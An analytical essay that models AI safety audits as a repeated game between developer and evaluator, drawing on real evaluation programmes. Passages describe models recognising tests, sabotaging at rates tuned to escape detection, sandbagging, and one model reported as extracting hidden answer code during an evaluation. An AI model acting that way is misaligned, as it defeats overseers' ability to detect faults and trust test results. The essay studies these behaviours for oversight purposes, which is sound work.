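# Incentives for honest safety testing when audit results are noisy and private

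## Developer and evaluator as players in a repeated game

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and increasingly let outsiders test them too. The outsiders include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator may test a model on hacking or biology tasks, look for lying or sabotage, or read a company's internal records to judge whether its own account of the risks is sound. Participation is voluntary, and the two sides usually work under confidential contracts that differ from case to case (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

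Honest safety testing requires the developer to hand over the real model and the relevant records, and the evaluator to search hard and report what it finds. Each gains when both do this, but either can gain slightly more in the short run by doing less. Neither can observe what the other does, so each must rely on results that may be wrong and that the other may never see. Economists analyse such relationships as repeated games. The simplest case, in which each party sees exactly what the other did, is the benchmark for the harder ones.

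### What honest and dishonest conduct look like

In honest testing, the developer gives real access and an undoctored model, and the evaluator searches diligently and reports what it finds. Either party cuts corners if it departs from this in a way that saves it money or effort or improves its position in the short term.

A developer that knows roughly which tasks the evaluator will set can cut corners by training the model on close copies of them, so that it behaves well on those tasks without changing how it behaves elsewhere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) lists similar cases from other industries: diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other makers' ink during testing and rejected it some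 months after an update.

A developer can also withhold logs, the records of what a model did during training or internal use, or let the evaluator test one version and release another. Evaluators find it hard to rule out a switch even when nobody suspects one. In April 2026 the UK institute's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Nothing in that account shows bad faith, but the evaluator could hardly have distinguished a developer that had fixed the flaw from one that had not.

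Confidentiality can be different from a hidden breach. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see sensitive internal data and interview staff, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the choice by saying that the details would help other developers go faster. Readers lose something by such redactions, but this is not the hidden breach that the theory is about, because METR had seen the evidence and had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

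An evaluator can cut corners by searching shallowly, for instance by running a standard set of questions and skipping the slow adversarial work, or by softening its report. It has reason to do so because staff time is expensive and it may lose its access after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely let outsiders tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

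Contracts can add to the pressure on evaluators. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. A month earlier, METR (2026) had published its judgement that an Anthropic report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic kept working with METR, and in October it gave six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This one case is evidence that candour does not always end the relationship, though developers value METR's reputation more than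 most evaluators'.

### A single round

Suppose a developer and an evaluator go through one round of testing. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, that party gets 1.5 and the honest one gets −0.5.

| | Evaluator honest | Evaluator cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer honest** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

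These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The developer's payoff of 1 represents the value it gets from honest outside testing. Brundage and colleagues mention finding flaws before they cause costly incidents and gaining the trust of hesitant customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason. The evaluator's payoff of 1 represents what it learns and the reputation it earns from sound reports. The temptation, g, is what a party gains in one round by cutting corners when its partner is honest, here 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The exposure, l, is what a party loses by being honest when its partner cuts corners, here also 0.5.

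If the two meet only once, both cut corners. If the evaluator is honest, the developer gets 1.5 by cutting corners and 1 by being honest. If the evaluator cuts corners, the developer gets 0 by doing the same and −0.5 by being honest. Cutting corners is better either way, and the evaluator faces the same payoffs. Both cutting corners is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither party can do better by changing its own choice alone, and it is the only one in the table. Each gets 0, but each would get 1 if both were honest. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than both being honest, because 1.5 and −0.5 average to only 0.5.

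With different payoffs, honesty can be an equilibrium even in a single round. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes such a game involving add-on packages for language models. An auditor that gives an incorrect verdict forfeits a stake larger than any bribe it could collect, and the only equilibrium is a harmless package and a truthful audit. This works if someone can tell which verdicts were wrong and seize the stake. Without such an enforcer, a developer and an evaluator can rely only on their dealings with each other.

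The inspection game is a closer rival to the prisoner's dilemma. In it, the inspector benefits from checking only if there is a violation to find. A violator gains b but loses a penalty P if inspected, while an inspection costs the inspector c and a catch is worth v. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because certain inspection would deter all violations and then inspecting would be a waste. In equilibrium, the inspector checks with probability b/P, which leaves the other party indifferent between violating and complying, and the other party violates with probability c/v, which leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. A heavier penalty therefore reduces inspections but does not change the violation rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) adopts this "paradox of penalties" from the older literature. The inspection game fits an evaluator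 that profits only from catching violations. The prisoner's dilemma fits better where the evaluator also gains from a thorough test that a sound model passes, and where the developer wants that test to be thorough.

### Many rounds

Developers and evaluators usually work together more than once. METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's *Featured Research* lists four pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026.

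A party in a continuing relationship weighs what it gains today against what it loses later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 if δ is 0.5 and 10 if δ is 0.9. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A party that does not mind waiting but thinks each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last has a δ of 0.9.

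A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for what to do after anything that might have happened. Take the plan of permanent withdrawal: be honest as long as both parties always have been, and after any breach cut corners in every later round. (Ending the tests outright comes to the same thing if no testing is also worth 0.) Suppose that both parties follow this plan and that each sees the other's conduct without error. A party that stays honest gets 1/(1 − δ) in all. A party that breaches gets 1.5 once and 0 ever after. Honesty is at least as good when

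1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

For a temptation of size g, the threshold is g/(1 + g). A threshold of one third is easy to meet, because a party that discounts future rounds only because the relationship might end needs to expect at least one and a half rounds, counting the present one.

The threat to withdraw must also be believable. It is here because, once the other party starts cutting corners, staying honest brings −0.5 and withdrawing brings 0, so the injured party prefers to withdraw. Game theorists call plans that remain optimal after every possible history a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The exposure must be positive, but its size does not affect the threshold, because under these plans nobody stays honest with a known cheat.

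Even exact observation can be slow. A developer that trains to the test may be discovered only months later, when customers use the model. If a breach is discovered after k rounds, the party that committed it can collect 1.5 in each of those rounds before withdrawal starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. For a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.76.

The repeated game has stable outcomes other than honesty. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient parties can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each more than it can secure alone. In the example, each can secure 0 by always cutting corners. Patient parties can therefore sustain honest testing in every round, but both cutting corners forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Patient parties can also sustain an arrangement in which the evaluator is always honest and the developer cuts corners in every third round,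 with the evaluator withdrawing if the developer does so more often. The developer then averages about 1.17 and the evaluator 0.5. The evaluator would accept more corner-cutting than this, since its average stays above 0 as long as the developer cuts corners in fewer than two rounds out of three. The folk theorem does not determine which arrangement the parties reach. That depends on bargaining power and on what each expects of the other.

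### How well the payoffs fit

The evaluator's −0.5 is the least certain number in the table. An evaluator that vouches for a doctored model has wasted its work and loses credibility if the deception is discovered. Otherwise it may lose nothing, since it keeps its access, publishes a report and collects any fee. How much the deception matters to an evaluator probably depends on why it does the work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, and false data defeats the purpose of its work. Accenture is Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator, meaning that it works inside the company. Anthropic pays it directly and the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should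 hold no equity in the company they assess, but a large client can matter to a firm as much as a shareholding does.

The evaluator's threat to withdraw is believable because continuing with a developer it knows is cheating gives it −0.5, while withdrawing gives it 0. If continuing gave it +0.3 instead, it would rather continue than withdraw. The threat would then not be believable, and a developer that understood this could cheat in every round. More elaborate punishments might still work if both parties were patient, but simple withdrawal would not.

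The stakes are also asymmetric. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, and Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Size alone doesn't affect the calculation. If all the developer's payoffs were multiplied by a million, its threshold would still be 1/3. The threshold depends on the temptation to cheat relative to the value of the relationship. If cheating on one big launch gains a developer as much as four rounds of honest testing are worth, it needs a δ of at least 4/5, and the arrangement fails if the more tempted party is too impatient, whatever the other does. A developer that can easily find another evaluator also loses less when the first one leaves. Evaluators have some alternatives too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in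 one exercise.

The relationship also has to be open-ended. If both parties know which round is the last, both cut corners in it because there is no later round to reward honesty. Honesty in the round before then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo Research has four months and Transluce six weeks. Taken alone, these fixed terms have the same problem. But OpenAI and Transluce have also said that they intend to hold a further assessment in early 2027, and the prospect of renewal gives both a reason to behave well now.

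In the table, "the developer" stands for people who may disagree about how much an evaluator should see. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

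The public bears much of the risk but is not a player in the game. Each party's payoff of 1 excludes the harm that a missed danger would do to others, so an equilibrium that suits both parties, even outright collusion, can be bad for everyone else. METR told readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

The table also leaves out the AI model, which Kovařík and colleagues treat as the player that matters. They argue that tests will stop being informative unless evaluators allow for systems recognising tests and adapting to them, and that game theory helps by making the assumptions behind a safety argument explicit. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it catches no sabotage, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is as likely as not to be misaligned,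 meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a fixed 1% of all tasks, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

That reasoning fails if the assistant is strategic. If it can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and the clean record is worthless as evidence. If it cannot tell them apart, and gains nothing from honest work, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it plants ten flaws on average. If it can only sometimes tell them apart, more tests may not help, because an assistant that can expect an unmistakable sign of real use does best to behave until that sign appears, however many tests come first. Kovařík and colleagues argue that it is speculation about future methods to say that companies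 will always make tests realistic enough, or that researchers will detect scheming by examining a model's internals. Their concern has since gained support from METR, which caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained a task's expected answer and observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment.

The argument also applies to a developer that trains to the test. The bad case is then the normal one, because the developer knows which version goes to the evaluator and which to customers. Kovařík and colleagues also warn against trusting such game-theoretic models too far. Enough testing cannot make the harm as small as one likes if a system can do damage that the evaluator does not recognise, although the version with indistinguishable tests might suggest that it can. Likewise, the threshold of 1/3 holds for parties that see every breach, but an evaluator given a doctored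 model may well see nothing wrong.

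## What makes an audit result noisy and private

An audit result can be noisy without being private, as when both parties see a score that is wrong. It can also be private without being noisy, as when a perfectly accurate log is kept secret.

### False alarms and missed breaches

In this setting, an audit result is what one party learns about the other's conduct, simplified to good or bad. It differs from a finding about the model. A model that helps with a cyberattack during a test has a dangerous ability, but the developer that handed it over for testing was honest. The evaluator gets a bad result when something suggests that the developer doctored the model or held back records, for example if the model behaves well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones of the same kind. The developer needs different evidence about the evaluator, such as whether the evaluator finds a flaw the developer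 already knows about.

Two numbers describe how reliable such a result is. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of a bad result when the other party was honest. The detection rate, d, is the probability of a bad result when the other party cut corners. A perfect test has α = 0 and d = 1. If d equals α, the result is uninformative, because a bad result is equally likely whether the other party was honest or cut corners.

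The likelihood ratio, d/α, measures how strongly a bad result points to corner-cutting. In the running example, each result is wrong with probability ε = 0.1, whatever the other party did. So α is 0.1, d is 0.9, and a bad result multiplies the odds of corner-cutting by nine. If the evaluator initially thinks the developer cuts corners in one round out of ten, the odds are 1 to 9. A bad result raises the probability of corner-cutting to only 50%, even though the test is right 90% of the time. A good result divides the initial odds by nine, lowering the probability to about 1.2%.

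The ratio does not describe a test completely. A test with α = 0.01 and d = 0.09 also has a ratio of 9, but it misses 91% of breaches, so a good result from it means very little. Detectability, χ², takes both good and bad results into account. Most tests produce a score or transcripts rather than a verdict, so the two error rates also depend on the chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off means catching more breaches but also wrongly flagging more honest partners.

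False alarms add up over a long relationship. If both parties in the running example are honest for ten rounds, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them gets a bad result along the way.

### Error by accident and error on purpose

Some audit error is random. For example, an evaluator may sample a few hundred transcripts out of millions, or a bug in the scoring script may mark a correct answer as wrong. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that testing a system of several models instead of a single model adds sources of variance. Random error shrinks as the evaluator runs more tests.

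Error that a party causes on purpose does not shrink in that way. If the developer has trained the model on copies of the evaluator's tasks, running those tasks again gives the same misleading result. A developer that is willing to cheat will also prefer a method that the evaluator is unlikely to catch. Incentives therefore depend on the detection rate for the breaches a party would choose, which may be far below the rate for an average flaw. Similarly, an evaluator that wants to save effort can skip the work that the developer is least able to check.

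Time pressure makes an audit miss more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR. It narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI did not hide the short schedule from SecureBio, so this was not a secret breach.

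The AI model can also bias a result that both parties want to get right. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's tests as proxies that may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they misestimated the rate of misbehaviour. Repeating the same test will not remove this error, even though neither party causes it.

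### Shared, private and almost-shared results

A result is shared when both parties see it and each knows the other has seen it. Economists call this public monitoring. For example, if a developer refuses an evaluator's request for training logs, both know about the refusal. A shared result can still be wrong. If a test runs on a faulty server and both parties watch the score come in, they see the same wrong number, but they can agree in advance on how to respond to it.

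Only one party sees a private result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and in tests by government bodies. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also administers its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps prompts in reserve so it can rotate them. Secret prompts make it harder for a developer to train to the test, which should raise the evaluator's detection rate. But a developer that cannot see the prompts also has less evidence of whether the evaluator searched hard.

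Results can also be almost shared. Suppose the developer and the evaluator read the same transcripts and separately decide whether the model was cheating. If each misreads the transcripts 1% of the time, they agree about 98% of the time. But neither can be certain what the other concluded, so neither can be certain how the other will react.

Private results may be independent or correlated. They are independent if, given how both parties behaved, knowing one party's result does not help predict the other's. For example, an evaluator might check the developer by sampling logs at random, while the developer checks the evaluator by counting how many known flaws it found. An unlucky sample does not affect that count. When results are correlated, the same accident can mislead both parties. If the test environment keeps crashing, the evaluator may suspect that the developer doctored the model,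 and the developer may receive a thin report and suspect that the evaluator was lazy.

The table compares the two cases when both parties are honest. Each party has a 10% chance of a false alarm in both columns. In the correlated column, half of each party's false alarms coincide with a false alarm for the other party.

| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| **Both get a good result** | 81% | 85% |
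| **Only the developer gets a bad result** | 9% | 5% |
| **Only the evaluator gets a bad result** | 9% | 5% |
| **Both get a bad result** | 1% | 5% |

In the independent case, a party that gets a bad result sees only a 10% chance that its partner got one too. In the correlated case the chance is 50%, so the party can infer something about its partner's result from its own. The running example uses private, independent results with ε = 0.1. Results in real engagements are probably more correlated, because both parties rely on the same test environment and work to the same deadline.

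### How often AI audits are wrong

Measuring α and d requires somebody who knows the right answer. Blind auditing exercises are designed for this. One team builds a model with a hidden fault, and another team tries to find the fault without being told what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise, in which four teams audited a model trained to pursue an objective that it did not reveal. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. Four teams are too few to give a precise detection rate. Even if all four had worked under the same conditions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. The difference in access is more informative, since the team with the least access was the one that failed.

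In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave an AI agent the same puzzle. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the exercise to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Auditors' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Tools that produced useful evidence on their own often did little to help an AI agent that used them.

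Every model in these exercises had something to find, so the results measure detection and cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that did include clean models. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed when tested. A second team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Training the models a little further on a correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the clean models too, so an auditor that treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. Any error rate estimated from only five models would be very rough.

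These exercises are the closest thing to a measurement of ε, but they are only a rough guide. A planted fault resembles a doctored model, but the people who planted it were not protecting a product launch. Nobody has published both α and d for a commercial audit of an AI developer, or measured how well developers detect a lazy evaluator. The 10% in the running example was chosen for convenience, and the true error rate could be much higher for some breaches.

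Brundage and colleagues are similarly cautious about what auditors can detect. They sort audits into four assurance levels, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice, so on their account no current audit can rule out such deception.

Parties can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate, and more testing would not settle which rule to use. A developer and an evaluator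 with access to the same runs can therefore reach opposite results if they score them by different rules.

The volume of material also adds error when evaluators rely on unreliable tools to get through it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and three outside researchers then investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The researchers disclosed this problem, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

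### Who gets to see what

Much of what is private depends on contracts, which can limit access or publication. Limits on access determine what the evaluator learns about the developer, so they affect α and d. Limits on publication, such as Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment, determine what everyone else learns. They don't change what the two parties know about each other, but they can weaken any punishment that depends on outsiders.

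In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, the company and its evaluators shared findings that were mostly hidden from everyone else. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI got a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

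### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's newest programme has outside assessors work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

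According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered the firms "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

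The four assignments differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
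| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and tests; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and data, the results of training runs and intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security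 or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's publication terms, which thezvi quotes, follow the same pattern. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to drop a finding because it looks bad. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe its constraints "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

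Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who go on site and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

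METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. In October, Mother Jones reports, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

Critics compared the terms with Altman's pledge. "The assessors have very narrow scopes to their access," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three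 safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given what Altman had promised.

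thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thought that the dismissals might make the remaining staff wary of talking to assessors. Mother Jones went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what is investigated. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses, and the article lists OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo without mentioning the promise not to hide unfavourable data.

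OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they can follow a process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

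The critics are right about Altman's pledge, and Transluce's own announcement supports them. The programme's terms do, however, make audit results somewhat more reliable. A refused request is a result that both parties observe with almost no error, since both know what the assessor asked for and what it received. If the assessor can also publish the refusal, outsiders learn of it too. Access to training data should make it easier to detect whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test, which is an important kind of corner-cutting. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another evaluator, has argued that outsiders need such records to establish this, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

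The terms do much less about evidence that an assessor does not know exists. An assessor cannot request a log it has never heard of, so OpenAI never has to be seen refusing it. Employees are the most likely source of leads to such evidence. "They help you find your blind spots," as Von Arx put it. The interview rules therefore matter more than their place in the contracts might suggest.

The programme has yet to show how these terms work in practice. Transluce's six weeks run from early December into January 2027, and Apollo has not announced a start date. The planned follow-up with Transluce is to last about eight weeks and cover more models and information on how test results influence release decisions.

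## Why private results undo the threat of punishment

The threat of permanent withdrawal keeps both parties honest when each sees every breach, provided that δ is at least 1/3. When results contain errors, an honest party sometimes looks guilty. If both parties see the results, the threat still works, but false alarms cause losses. If each party sees only its own result, the threat can fail because the party meant to carry it out does better by staying quiet.

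### The cost of false alarms

Suppose for now that the evaluator is always honest and only the developer is tempted. Each round, both parties see a result about the developer. After a bad result, a public lottery ends the relationship with probability φ. Otherwise testing continues as before.

Let V be the total value of this arrangement to an honest developer, with future rounds discounted. It gets 1 now, and the relationship survives the round with probability 1 − αφ, so

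V = 1 + δ(1 − αφ)V.

Cutting corners once brings g more now but raises the chance of an ending from αφ to dφ. It does not pay as long as

δφ(d − α)V ≥ g.

The parties want φ to be no higher than necessary, so they set it where the two sides are equal. Even then, false alarms sometimes end an honest relationship. The expected loss is αφδV per round, which comes to

gα/(d − α).

In the running example, the loss is 0.5 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.0625 per round, so the developer earns 0.9375 per round from honest testing instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, φ is about 7%, and an honest relationship lasts about 135 rounds on average.

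Patience does not reduce this expected loss, since δ does not appear in the formula. A more patient developer has more to lose, so a smaller φ is enough to deter it, but the lower chance of punishment is offset by the greater value lost. For a given g, the expected loss depends only on the likelihood ratio d/α, because the formula can also be written as g/(d/α − 1). Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few breaches. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lowers the expected loss only to about 0.056, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% lowers it to about 0.006.

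The evaluator is tempted too. If a bad result about either party can end the relationship, each party also loses from false alarms about the other, and the loss to each roughly doubles to 0.125. Very patient parties can avoid the doubling by ending the relationship only when both results are bad in the same round. With independent errors, this happens 1% of the time if both are honest and 9% of the time if one cuts corners. The ratio is still nine, so a loss of 0.0625 to each is enough to deter both. But because two bad results rarely coincide, the probability φ of ending the relationship when they do must be high. It must be about 74% at δ = 0.9, and if δ is below about 0.87, no φ is high enough.

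In all these arrangements, the plan gives both parties good reason to be honest, so both know that a bad result is a false alarm. They still end the relationship, because each expects the other to stop being honest, and staying honest with a partner that has stopped brings −0.5. The bad result works as an agreed signal to stop only because both parties see it.

### Moving value instead of destroying it

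Ending the relationship punishes both parties. If the results show which party probably cut corners, future value can instead be shifted from that party to the other. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the folk theorem then holds despite errors in the results. Their main condition is that a deviation by one party never produces the same distribution of shared results as a deviation by the other.

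Two separate results, one about each party, meet this condition. If the developer cuts corners, a bad result about the developer becomes more likely, and the result about the evaluator is unchanged. A single verdict on the whole engagement does not meet the condition, because either party could be at fault for a bad verdict. According to a blog summary of the paper, *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), almost all games have a suitable way of playing if the number of possible results is at least the total number of actions available to the two parties. Here the parties have four actions in total, which matches the four possible combinations of two good-or-bad results but exceeds the two possible values of a single verdict.

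The developer and the evaluator could transfer value between them by setting aside a small share of rounds in which one party may cut corners while the other stays honest, and letting past results decide who benefits. Giving such a round to the evaluator instead of the developer lowers the developer's payoff by 2 and raises the evaluator's by 2, so their total stays the same. To deter the developer, a bad result must reduce its future value by 0.625, or about a third of what it loses when one such round goes to the evaluator. Each of these rounds wastes value because it produces a joint payoff of 1 instead of 2. But over a long relationship, false alarms about one party largely cancel false alarms about the other. More patient parties need to set aside a smaller share of rounds, and the loss approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

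However, agreed rounds of corner-cutting are a poor way to transfer value between the parties in safety testing, because every dishonest test puts the public at risk. Payments could transfer value without that risk.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, work through a prisoner's dilemma in which the shared result does not show who defected. The result is good with probability 90% if both players cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. One player's defection only doubles the chance of a bad result, so by the formula above the loss from deterrence equals the whole temptation. The players do slightly better if they sometimes defect at random, which raises their best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04. When a player defects, the result becomes a much more informative test of its partner, because the partner's defection then raises the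 chance of a bad result from 20% to 90%.

### Why a party ignores a private bad result

Now suppose each party sees only its own result about the other. The results are independent, each is wrong 10% of the time, and δ is 0.9. Each party plans to stay honest until it first sees a bad result, and to cut corners from then on.

Three values determine whether they will follow this plan. Let B be the total value to a party when both are still honest, W its value when it has withdrawn but its partner is still honest, and S its value when it is still honest but its partner has withdrawn. If both have withdrawn, each gets 0. Then

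W = 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × W

S = −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × S

B = 1 + 0.9 × (0.81B + 0.09W + 0.09S).

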